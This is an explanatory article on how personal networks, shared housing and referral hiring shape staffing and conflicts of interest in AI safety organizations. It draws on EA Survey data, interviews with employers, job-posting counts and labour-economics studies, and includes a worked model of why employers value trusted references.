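# Personal networks, referral hiring and conflicts of interest in AI safety organizations

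## Who belongs to these networks, and how did they come to know one another?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than people. Many of its organizations grew out of two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists. Members of those communities were often friends, housemates or partners before they became colleagues, or before one of them helped decide another's grant. Hiring through referrals, meaning recommendations by someone the employer already knows, may therefore shut out people without such ties. The ties may also create conflicts of interest, in which a private relationship could bias an official decision or appear to. How serious either problem is depends on how many people in the field have such ties and how the ties came about.

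### Two communities and a field

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, took shape about 15 years ago. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. In the United States, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had both worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to rank charities by the good they do per dollar. Early EA money went largely to malaria nets and deworming pills. AI became a higher priority later, partly because of longtermism, the view that the welfare of people far in the future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces that shift through interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London.

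The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on better reasoning. Yudkowsky already worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that prepares for smarter-than-human machines, so AI risk was a topic on LessWrong from the beginning. The rationalist and effective altruism (EA) communities shared many members early on. In EA's 2014 community survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2024 the share was below 10%.

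The boundaries of AI safety itself are less settled. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It then shows that this definition fits badly with how many people in the field talk, since they tend to mean catastrophic risks from future systems. Claims that the field is close-knit concern the people who work on those risks. The broad definition also covers a researcher who studies racial bias in face recognition and may never have met an effective altruist.

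Several kinds of organization work on AI safety. Research nonprofits such as MIRI and Redwood Research study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, or how to contain systems that don't. Evaluators such as METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, run their own safety teams. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Training programmes supply people to all of these organizations. MATS runs fellowships, which are temporary mentored placements, and BlueDot Impact teaches online courses.

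### From a website to a shared address

Many people first encountered these networks through reading. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed described a small canon that newcomers read: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, MacAskill's books and a set of blogs. People who shared this reading could argue with one another on LessWrong or the EA Forum, under their own names or stable pseudonyms, and good commenters gained a reputation among readers who had never met them.

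Local groups introduced readers to one another, and still do. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their career plans. AI safety now has groups of its own. *Join a community*, a web directory for newcomers, puts the number at about 60 worldwide, most of them in major cities and typically meeting weekly. It advises anyone without one nearby to try the local EA or rationalist group instead, so the older communities still serve as a way into the newer field.

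Conferences then connected people in different cities. EA Global and its regional offshoots, the EAGx events, give much of their time to one-to-one meetings that attendees book in advance, so a student can arrange half an hour with a research director. In the 2024 survey, 31.6% of those who answered said they had made a valuable new personal connection at one of these conferences in the past year. A reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an EA Forum post with a set of career stories, noticed that the stories featured direct encouragement to consider a specific kind of work, often given at a workshop or another in-person event. This is one reader's impression of hand-picked stories, but it fits the survey.

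Someone who takes a job or a fellowship after such a conversation will often move to Berkeley, Oxford or London, where shared workplaces strengthen their ties to others in the field. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses staff from several safety organizations, as well as visiting researchers and fellows. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, runs Lighthaven, a former Berkeley inn that is now a campus for conferences, workshops and longer stays. In Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared a building for years. Sharing space saves rent and makes it easy to ask the person at the next desk for help. It also means that employees of different organizations, some of which compete for the same funding, eat lunch together every day.

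Housing works in much the same way. Taillandier and colleagues list shared houses among the ordinary habits of effective altruists, along with annual conferences, informal meetups and blogs. This fits the movement's demographics. Drawing on a 2019 survey, they describe its members as mostly between 25 and 34, highly educated, and living in the United States or Britain. A graduate who arrives in Berkeley for a placement of a few months needs a room quickly in an expensive city, and people from the same circle are the most likely to offer one. When a tenant leaves a group house, the others choose a replacement, usually someone they know or someone a friend vouches for, so the house keeps recruiting from the network that set it up even after its founders have left. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, on the English coast, formalized the idea in 2018 by offering free or cheap room and board to people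 working on EA and AI safety projects.

Some of these people became couples, as people in their twenties and thirties do when they work and socialize together. The public record has individual cases but no rates, so nobody can say whether this happens more here than in medicine or the theatre. One case is well documented. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency, mentions that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who now works at the company. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, had disclosed their engagement and a shared household when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Most such relationships concern nobody else, but they can do harm when one partner or housemate has power over the other's job, funding or home.

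### What the EA Survey shows about personal contact

The best data on how people enter these networks come from the EA Survey, which effective altruists have run since 2014. In the *EA Survey 2022*, a personal contact was the most common way of first hearing about effective altruism (22.6%), and 44.0% of respondents said personal contact with effective altruists was important in getting them involved. In the next survey, which had 2,078 respondents in 2024, personal contact was still the most common way of first hearing about the movement (17.9%), followed by the careers organization 80,000 Hours (15.8%). Respondents could choose several reasons for getting involved, and 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours while 45% chose personal contact.

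So most people do not come in through a friend. What personal contact seems to affect is how far in they go. The 2024 figures separate people with low engagement, who at most read articles or attend events, from highly engaged people, who go to EA Global, organize groups or work at EA organizations:

| 2024 survey | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA through a personal contact | 15.6% | 19.9% |
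| Personal contact was important for getting involved | 26.5% | 60.9% |
| Personal contact was among the largest influences on their ability to do good in the past year | 17.9% | 60.9% |
| Made a valuable new connection through an existing one in the past year | 16.6% | 41.4% |
| Made no valuable new connection through any listed source in the past year | 54.5% | 12.6% |

The gap in the first row is small and the others are wide. Part of the difference is built into the categories, since a person who works at an EA organization can hardly avoid knowing effective altruists. Friendships may also be either a cause or a result of getting involved. A question from the 2019 round suggests that ties are unevenly distributed. It asked how many people in the community respondents could turn to for help or advice, and the most common answer was none. In the top engagement category, 60.7% had more than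 ten such people, compared with 13.7% one category down and under 2% below that. The community therefore has a densely connected core and a large, loosely connected periphery, and the people who run organizations and decide on grants are probably in the core.

Among respondents in 2024, 52.2% of women and 43.3% of men said personal contact was important for getting involved. Non-white respondents relied more on 80,000 Hours and online programmes than white respondents did.

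All these figures come from people who chose to take the survey, many of whom reached it through EA channels. For example, 18.5% came through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the share who first heard of EA there from 15.8% to 11.5%. The survey also covers effective altruists in general, including people whose whole involvement is a monthly donation to a malaria charity, so it is only indirect evidence about the staff of AI safety organizations.

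### Why a small field becomes densely connected

Suppose 50 people live in ten houses of five and work in five offices of ten, with one person from each office in every house. Each person then knows four housemates and nine colleagues, 13 people in all. Of the 1,225 possible pairs in the group (50 × 49 / 2), 325 know each other directly, a little over a quarter. The other 900 pairs all have an acquaintance in common, because each person has a housemate who works in the other's office.

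The network here is dense because people share houses with people from other offices. If the ten people in each office filled two houses, every housemate would already be a colleague, the number of linked pairs would fall to 225, and the five offices would have no connection with one another. Real networks lie somewhere between these two arrangements, and shared offices, conferences and mixed group houses push the field towards the denser one.

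A shortage of funders has a similar effect. When most organizations apply to one or two grantmakers, the grantmakers' staff come to know nearly everyone, and grantees meet one another through them. Open Philanthropy's early grants in the area included $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and about $14 million to MIRI. Geography narrows the circle further. Ahmed called the movement a marriage of the Bay Area and "Oxbridge" in the Overthink interview. People also change jobs without leaving the circle. Karnofsky went from GiveWell, which rates charities, to Open Philanthropy, which funds safety work, and then to Anthropic, an AI company, and presumably kept the acquaintances he made at each.

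The lack of an established academic discipline for AI risk may have mattered as much as any of this. Taillandier and colleagues recount that Open Philanthropy first looked into AI risk in 2015 through informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about it. A year later Karnofsky concluded that the relevant knowledge didn't belong to any academic discipline, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. A foundation that wants to fund cancer research can consult oncologists it has never met, but Open Philanthropy had no comparable group of outside experts, so the people best placed to advise on the network's proposals were themselves in the network.

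The same number of ties makes up a smaller share of a larger field, however. In the imaginary group of 50, a grant investigator (the staff member who examines a possible grant) with 13 housemates or colleagues would have ties to about 27% of the others. In a field of 1,000, the same 13 people would make up 1.3%.

### An outside study of the community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest academic description of the AI safety community. Published in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, it examines how the community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organizational practices. It draws on material from web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

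Ahmed and colleagues mainly argue that several overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their view, building the community and doing the research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career based on what people there say, goes to work on language models at a tech company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums. The same set of people shapes the student's social life, reading and employment. As such members spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, the community gains a lasting voice in debates about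 AI.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) how the research began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting a "tightly clustered community" at AI events, one that was well placed but outside the mainstream. Then in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, since convicted of fraud, began giving it large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The researchers started with the fund's grants to find out who did AI safety work, and noticed that people came from a few disciplines: computer science and engineering, statistics, mathematics, and some physics and philosophy. Some recipients were not part of the community, such as computer science professors who used the money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and saw it as just another grant.

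*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a code of research practice, treats the study as an ethnography and highlights its account of close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The account is useful as description, but it can't establish how dense the network is, because it rests on practices at four sites rather than a count of who knows whom. The study also deserves some caution because Ahmed is an open critic of the community, and because Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to get published elsewhere.

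The word "merged" also seems too strong. Taillandier and colleagues heard a good deal of disagreement within EA, including from a researcher at Open Philanthropy who described a disconnect between the movement's leaders, who had moved towards existential risk, and the rest of its members. People who share parties and houses can still disagree sharply over what the money should buy. The boundary with outsiders looks firmer. Across more than 6,000 papers, people who publish on AI safety mostly write with one another, as do people who publish on AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals more with present-day harms such as discrimination. The links between the two groups are few and fragile.

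### The field in 2026

Much of this describes the field when it was smaller. When Ahmed and colleagues began their research in 2022, the community was not especially big, and Ahmed asked the others why the work would matter if the community had dissolved a year later. Ahmed told Hendrix that by 2024 it was bigger than ever and had found ways to bring in new people. The range of employers has widened too. Ahmed said in the Overthink interview that the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists jobs thought to reduce AI risk, had come to include Microsoft and the British government. Safety teams in companies and public bodies now recruit from machine learning, security and the civil service, and many of their staff have no ties to EA or the rationalists.

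In 2024, roughly 30% of the newest effective altruists named personal contact as a major influence on their ability to do good, compared with about 40% of older cohorts. This may reflect a real change, or newcomers may just have had less time to make friends.

Leaders of effective altruism (EA) resist having the movement equated with AI safety. AFP's November 2026 report followed months of hostile attention, during which the Trump adviser David Sacks placed EA-linked groups in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, the organization behind the income pledge, thought it was good that EA has no leader, even if its story sometimes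 goes untold as a result. Robinson said EA was recovering from the difficult years after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in 2022, and pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York in October 2026.

Robinson's point about money is a fair correction to anyone who treats the two as the same, but it has less bearing on personal ties. A movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still supply a large share of the people who run AI safety organizations. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the New York conference, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". That description has some merit, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom AFP counts among the key figures of EA's early days, now keeps his distance from it. But a loose identity makes membership hard to observe. Ahmed recalled people in EA-branded clothing who said that they weren't really effective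 altruists and just liked the community. Someone like that might deny being a member and still share a house with a grantmaker. Past employers, landlords and housemates are therefore a better guide to people's connections than the labels they accept.

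## How much AI safety hiring goes through personal connections?

No AI safety organization seems to have published the share of its staff hired through referrals, and nobody has counted it across the field. A dense network makes it easy to hire friends and acquaintances but doesn't show how often employers do so. The best direct evidence is a handful of interviews from 2026, in which most participants treated a personal connection as the usual way to hire a generalist, meaning someone who works in operations, management or organization-building rather than research. In the wider economy, something like a third to a half of workers found their jobs through someone they knew, so AI safety may rely heavily on connections and still be fairly ordinary.

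### Four different numbers

A complaint that a field "hires through connections" could mean that many new hires had a referral, that many applicants had one, that a referral improves an applicant's odds, or that employers fill many jobs without advertising them. The figures for these can differ widely, even within one company.

*Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?* (Brown, Setren and Topa, 2012) uses the hiring records of a US financial services company, where 62,127 applications for 315 positions led to 340 hires. Referred candidates made up 6% of applicants, 21% of interviewees and 29% of hires. Roughly one in 38 referred applicants was hired, compared with one in 240 others, so referred applicants were about six times as likely to get a job. Brown and colleagues do not claim that referrals caused this gap, since employees may simply refer stronger candidates.

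The contrast is sharper in data from Ashby, a recruiting software company. Westmark (2025), in *Are referred candidates more likely to get hired?*, analysed 38 million applications from 2021 to 2024. Referrals made up 1% of the total. Of the referred candidates, 40% got an interview and 16% of those got an offer, or about 6.4% overall. People who applied on their own had far worse odds, falling to about 2 offers per 1,000 applications by the end of the period, but they remained the main source of hires because so many applied. SHRM, a human resources association with roughly 500 staff, hires about half the people its employees refer. Even so, referrals made up only slightly more than 10% of its hires in 2024, according to SHRM's *Majority of Employee Referrals Made During Work Hours*.

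| Employer or dataset | Referrals as a share of applicants | Referrals as a share of hires | Success rate of referred candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company (Brown and colleagues) | 6% | 29% | about 2.6% hired |
| Ashby data (Westmark) | 1% | smaller than the share who applied on their own | about 6.4% offered a job |
| SHRM | not given | slightly over 10% | about 50% hired |

None of these figures covers jobs that employers never advertise. Brown and colleagues left out positions open only to existing staff and positions with a single applicant. If a manager at the company had offered a job directly to a former colleague, their data would not include that hire.

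AI safety employers have published almost no data on hiring through personal connections. The one exception is a fellowship that compared applicants' success rates by how they had heard about it. The shares of hires and applicants with a referral are unknown, as is the share of jobs that are never publicly advertised.

### The Linnik and Ismaili interviews

In 2026 Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili asked AI safety organizations how they find generalists. They approached about 20 organizations, and twelve responded. Their published findings draw on seven interviews and one written reply from senior staff, including people who lead operations, finance and hiring. Two of the interviews were with the same person, so the findings seem to come from seven people. The findings leave out at least five other interviews that were still under way at publication.

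Four participants said that a personal connection was the most common hiring channel, and all but one of the rest implied it. "Connection" here covers more than referrals. It includes approaching someone the organization already knows, following up a departing employee's recommendation, and hiring someone a staff member got to know at a conference. Some organizations had tried publicly advertised hiring rounds that anyone could enter, but these often brought in few applications, or candidates who the employer thought knew too little about the field.

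Some jobs went to insiders without anyone recommending them. Organizations recruited research managers from among past fellows, and researchers moved into management because there was no outside candidate. Leaders of young organizations did the operations work themselves and put off hiring. All of this keeps jobs within the field, but a survey of referrals would miss most of it.

A leader at a small, established research organization said that finding generalists was not among its main challenges, because a referral had solved its most recent operations problem. Linnik and Ismaili think such cases may partly hide a shortage that other organizations feel acutely. That seems right, and it also suggests why referral hiring would last, because an employer who can fill a job through a referral has little reason to build an open process for the next one. Another organization had hired a senior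 professional with no AI safety experience, who learned the necessary background in weeks and made the organization much more efficient.

Linnik and Ismaili interviewed seven people and call their findings directional. They say they ended the interviews because they ran out of time, not because new ones had stopped turning up new themes. Most of the organizations do field-building or governance, so the results provide little evidence about technical research groups. The interviewers also have a personal stake. Both were funding their own move into AI safety as generalists, and Linnik had applied to four programmes for generalists and got into one. They began with the idea that the field needed a dedicated generalist fellowship, and acknowledge that this may have shaped what they noticed. They add that people are more likely to publish complaints about hiring than reports that everything is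 fine.

Another problem, which they don't list, is that their questions prompted people to think about referrals. They write that the importance of connections came up without prompting, but they asked whether open hiring works for generalist roles or whether referrals, fellowships and moves from EA organizations do better. The answers also relied on memory, and a manager may remember one recommended hire more vividly than three who answered an advertisement.

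Other sources agree with the main finding but add less support than they appear to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material from spring 2026, concludes that personal connections look like a generalist's most promising route into a job. The review infers this by elimination, on the grounds that fellowships select for research skills and that it is hard to become an attractive candidate without a fellowship. Linnik and Ismaili gave feedback on the draft, so it is not fully independent of their work. For technical research, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and it describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

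Open hiring rounds reportedly draw few applicants in some cases and hundreds in others. Linnik and Ismaili's follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, mentions 670 applications for one role. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relays anecdotes of generalist openings with hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's expectations. The usual complaint may therefore be more about applicants' suitability than their number.

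### What employers advise and what they advertise

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organizations working to make advanced AI go well (*Survey results*, 2025). It asked whom they planned to hire, how people could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. The answers included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. For preparation, respondents most often named BlueDot's courses, followed by fellowships such as Talos and MATS. Several thought a course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background for jobs outside technical research.

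Respondents also urged candidates to publish their work as blog posts, software, videos or comments, so that employers could see they were capable and reasonable. They advised going to events and getting to know people, especially in Washington DC and for jobs at organizations that host events. 80,000 Hours added that conferences such as EA Global were a good place to meet employers.

This is good evidence that leaders think contacts help, but it doesn't show how many of their staff got jobs that way. Someone who takes the advice might meet a research director at a conference, later see a job advertised, and get it through an open round with a test that the director never marked. A survey could count that person as hired through networking or through open recruitment, depending on how it worded the question. Publishing is different because it lets an employer who has never met the candidate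 judge what they can do.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 roles that eight AI safety organizations had open on 17 June 2026, using the employers' own recruitment systems. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were classed as open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word like "intern" or "fellow" or the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Among the eleven advertisements that gave a minimum number of years' experience, the median was four.

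More than half of the roles were at two employers, the AI research company Goodfire (24) and the Center for AI Safety (15), according to *Coverage roster* (2026). The count omits Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research because their job pages had no feed that a program could read. The split by seniority also depends on how job titles are worded. "Research engineer" has no marked level, while "manager" counts as senior even when the job is office manager.

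Even a complete set of job advertisements couldn't show how much hiring happens without them, and *Method & limitations* (2026) warns that employers often don't post senior jobs or those they fill through networks. If the eight organizations had filled another 70 jobs this year by phoning people they knew, the snapshot would look the same. An advertisement also doesn't show who gets the job, because an employer can post a role, receive 300 applications and hire a former colleague the director had encouraged to apply. A count on a single day also over-represents slow searches. A vacancy that stays open for four months is four times as likely to appear as one that a well-connected manager fills in a month.

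Measuring unadvertised hiring would require listing everyone who joined an organization in a given year and checking whether each job was ever publicly advertised. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety. There are hints that senior jobs are advertised least often. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) notes that such roles may often not be public, and recommends its one-to-one advising to people who want them.

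Some jobs never exist as vacancies, so job boards can't record them. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes one example. Andrew Draganov was taking part in LASR Labs, a research programme in London, when the organization Arcadia Impact needed help with a funding application for a new team. Draganov helped write it, took on more tasks as they came up, and became the team's research lead. Nothing about this was underhand, and the appointment may well have been the best choice available.

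Some AI safety organizations do advertise generalist jobs openly. Linnik checked four job boards from 12 August to 17 September 2025 and found 25 AI safety positions, about five a week, that suited someone with a background in operations and organization-building. Nobody has reported how many of these positions went to people the employer already knew.

### Organizations that have published figures

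The only comparison of applicants' success by how they heard of an opportunity comes from a summer research fellowship run by the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which received 631 applications and accepted 31 people. Applicants had most commonly heard of it through personal connections and EA community sources. Each source's share of the fellows roughly matched its share of the applications, which suggests that connections didn't help people get selected.

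ERA's figures have some value as evidence because they cover a whole application round rather than a few managers' memories. But hearing about a fellowship from a friend helps much less than having that friend recommend you to the selectors. With only 31 places split among several sources, a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Fewer than half of the applications were for AI topics, and the fellowship was a temporary placement for early-career people, where an employer has less to lose from a poor choice.

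There seems to be no such comparison for jobs, but 80,000 Hours has published some numbers for its headhunting service, which is neither an open round nor a friend's recommendation. A hiring manager describes the person needed, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines the list. Candidates have to be in the database but don't have to know the employer. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter, and more than 40 placements since 2025.

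### The complaint of 2022 and what has changed

Concern about personal connections predates all of these figures. In the EA Forum post *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, sawyer (2022) argued that the movement would do better by its own standards if it depended less on who knew whom. The post drew mainly on experience in the part of EA concerned with existential risk.

Most of the post's evidence was about funding. Open Philanthropy expected to find most grants through "proactive searching and networking", and several other large donors took no general applications. A few funders supplied most of the movement's money. Grantmakers and grantees also seemed unusually close, and sawyer asked how many physicists share a group house with the person who evaluates their National Science Foundation grant. The post had much less evidence about jobs. It said that the 80,000 Hours job board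 didn't accept listings from employers, but a correction noted that the board had recently begun to. The original claim would have been weak evidence about hiring anyway, because a board that chooses its own listings can still choose openly advertised jobs.

The post's author was least confident that EA relied on connections more than other communities do, having found no good way to compare them. The author was more confident that this reliance becomes harmful at some level, and gave as examples that people hesitate to criticize their friends, that a circle of acquaintances can't grow as fast as a movement, and that an organization used to running on trust has few defences when someone abuses it.

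*EA is too reliant on personal connections* received several good replies. One commenter with experience of other funders thought EA was more open than most major philanthropy, because a useful Forum post could be enough to get a grantmaker's attention. The same commenter said that academic funders rely on elite credentials rather than acquaintance, as EA does, and that this also shuts people out. Another reply was that connections let people make decisions quickly and with few resources. A third was that employers need people who share the movement's values. According to that reply, growth might one day make personal ties unworkable, but this was no reason to accept the downsides of replacing them now.

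The author replied to the last point that caring about a mission is different from knowing the right people. Employers often treat acquaintance as a sign of commitment, but they could look for commitment directly. The author shared EA values but was outside the EA community when they joined the nonprofit BERI. The author's position seems stronger, at least for hiring, but employers would still have to distinguish commitment from fluency in the jargon.

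One commenter raised the most difficult objection to the post's thesis by citing an experiment in grantmaking. The FTX Future Fund had tried both an open call and a scheme that let selected people give out money using their own knowledge and contacts, and had found the second clearly better. The author agreed that this counted against the thesis for grants. But the evidence is limited, because the fund judged its own results within months, long before most of the projects could have succeeded or failed.

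It has since become easier to find an opening without knowing anyone. By September 2025, the 80,000 Hours board listed more than 300 AI safety roles. The EA Opportunities Board began adding full-time jobs in April 2026, and *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* reports that the board has about 7,900 monthly visitors, up from around 1,500 at the start of 2025. Funding has also become somewhat more open. Arcadia's new team got its first funding by applying to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment project, then applied to Coefficient Giving for computing costs.

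Employers haven't all moved in the same direction, however. SaferAI used to write a job advertisement, publicize it a little and choose from whoever applied. In *Building a high talent density organization*, a member of its team argues that the best people probably never apply, and recommends going through employees' networks and asking fellowship programmes and well-connected people for names. The writer also recommends asking a contact for the strongest candidate they can think of, then asking that candidate the same question, and so on. The writer had been sceptical of this last technique but found that it worked well. Hiring through networks can evidently increase even as the field grows and job boards improve, if employers come to see advertising as the passive option.

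### Is AI safety unusual?

Lester, Rivers and Topa (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*, conclude from earlier surveys that about half of all jobs in ordinary labour markets involve a referral somewhere in the hiring process. Most surveys of workers put the figure at 50% to 60%, while surveys of firms range from just under 40% of hires to well over half. IZA World of Labor's *How do social networks affect labor markets?* gives a lower range, 30% to 50% of workers. In a 2017 survey of 53,000 workers by the pay-data company PayScale, 34% had received a referral at their current employer, according to ERE's *Referral programs work best if you stay alert to their downside*.

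The estimates differ partly because studies count different things. Some surveys count anyone who first heard about a job from a friend or relative. The financial company in Brown and colleagues' study counted only people whom an employee had referred, and its human resources department verified the referral at the interview stage. A loose definition will produce a higher number than a strict one in the same workforce, and Linnik and Ismaili's "personal connection" is among the loosest.

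The fairest comparison would be with other professional work. Using about 5,000 survey responses from US workers between 2013 and 2018, Lester and colleagues found that family and friends matter more for low-skill jobs, while former colleagues and other business contacts matter more for high-skill ones. So it is common for a researcher to get a job through a former supervisor. In AI safety the two kinds of contact are harder to separate, since the former supervisor may also be a friend or a housemate. If the field is unusual, it may be in how many roles the same acquaintance plays, which counting referrals would not show.

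The evidence doesn't show that AI safety is unusual in how often it hires through connections. Participants in the 2026 interviews called connections the most common channel, but they could be that without supplying most hires. For example, an organization might find 35% of its staff through connections, 25% through job boards, 25% through fellowships and 15% through its own website. Connections would be its most common channel, yet 35% is towards the lower end of the range for the whole economy. Connections would also be the most common channel at an organization that found 90% of its staff that way.

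A cheap survey could answer much of this question. Lester and colleagues' data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks employed people how they learned about their current job. The possible answers include a friend or relative, a former colleague or business associate, and a current employee of the company. Asking a random sample of 200 AI safety staff the same question would estimate the share who learned of their jobs through personal connections to within about seven percentage points, and the result could be compared directly with other skilled occupations.

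## Why do employers prefer people they or their colleagues know?

Employers usually know more about referred candidates than about strangers, so even a fair employer may hire them more often than equally able strangers. This extra information is the best reason for relying on referrals, and experiments support it, though mostly for routine work. Employers also cite speed, limited capacity for supervision, confidentiality and a candidate's commitment to the mission. These reasons apply in fewer situations, and some of them justify checking candidates carefully more than they justify hiring acquaintances.

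### What a trusted reference adds

Suppose ability among candidates follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an employer hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least 1.5. An interview score equals the candidate's true ability plus random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. A very high score is probably partly luck, so a sensible employer estimates ability by multiplying the score by 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Here that halves the score, so a candidate needs a 3 to be hired. About 1.7% of strangers score that high.

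Now suppose a trusted colleague has worked with the candidate and can assess them with an error of only 0.5. The weight rises to 0.8, a score of 1.875 is enough, and about 4.7% of referred candidates pass. (Estimated ability has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the weight, so the bar is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean for strangers and 1.68 for referred candidates.) Although both groups are equally able, referred candidates pass nearly three times as often because their high scores are more reliable evidence of ability. Someone whose true ability is 2, well above the bar, has a 16% chance of getting the job as a stranger and a 60% chance with the reference.

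All of this depends on the reference being much more accurate than the interview. That is plausible if the referrer has watched the candidate do similar work and reports on it candidly. Many referrals are weaker, such as those from someone who talked to the candidate at a conference and thought they should apply. If the error in such a recommendation is 1, it is worth no more than an interview.

An employer could also learn more about strangers. Averaging four independent interviews, each with an error of 1, gives an error of 0.5, the same as the trusted reference's. Most strangers also have a former supervisor who knows their work as well as the colleague knows the referred candidate's, but the employer has never met this supervisor and can't tell how readily they praise people.

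### Scarce supervisors and a high bar

Interviewees in the 2025 study by MATS Research said that generic academic recommendations were of little use to them, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They relied most on having worked with the candidate directly or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which gave them much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

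MATS Research traces this preference to a shortage of supervisors. Many talented junior researchers want to enter the field, and money is sometimes available to pay them, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of the mentoring falls. An organization that can't train people must look for those who need little training, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. A bad hire would also use up scarce supervision, so the organization becomes extremely selective and wants evidence of how a person works.

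The worked example supports the step from selectivity to references. Raising the bar makes the more accurate source of information more valuable:

| Estimated ability needed | Strangers who pass | Referred candidates who pass | Referred candidates' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.9% | 13.2% | 1.7 times |
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 2.8 times |
| 2.0 | 0.23% | 1.3% | 5.4 times |

An organization short of supervisors most needs to know whether a candidate can work alone, but a fellowship mentor's endorsement may be least reliable on that point. A mentor who met the candidate every week has mostly seen them work with help. Interviewees also complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision.

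Some larger organizations were held back from growing by internal limits on headcount rather than by a lack of supervision. AI companies fill many of the jobs that put safety ideas into production with their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. This also favours insiders, but it has little to do with friendship.

MATS has an interest in the conclusion, since it runs one of the fellowships that the study describes as crucial hiring pipelines. But the study also recommends that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. This would make the field less dependent on acquaintance, because employers who learned how the scores related to later performance could use the judgement of a mentor they didn't know.

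The shortage may get worse for newcomers. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of the execution. They said senior engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. If organizations hire fewer juniors, fewer people will work with someone who could later vouch for them.

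### Speed, risk and secrecy

Filling a job through an open round takes a lot of work. At the financial company that Brown and colleagues studied, staff sifted the applications and then interviewed almost seven people for the average posting. A manager who phones a good former colleague avoids nearly all of this. The saving justifies a referral if the colleague is about as good as the person a search would have found, or if the delay would do more harm than the difference in quality. Hiring someone to run a test that must be finished before an AI model's release could meet the second condition. Hiring for a permanent research job seems less likely to, because the employer saves a couple of months once but works with the person hired for years.

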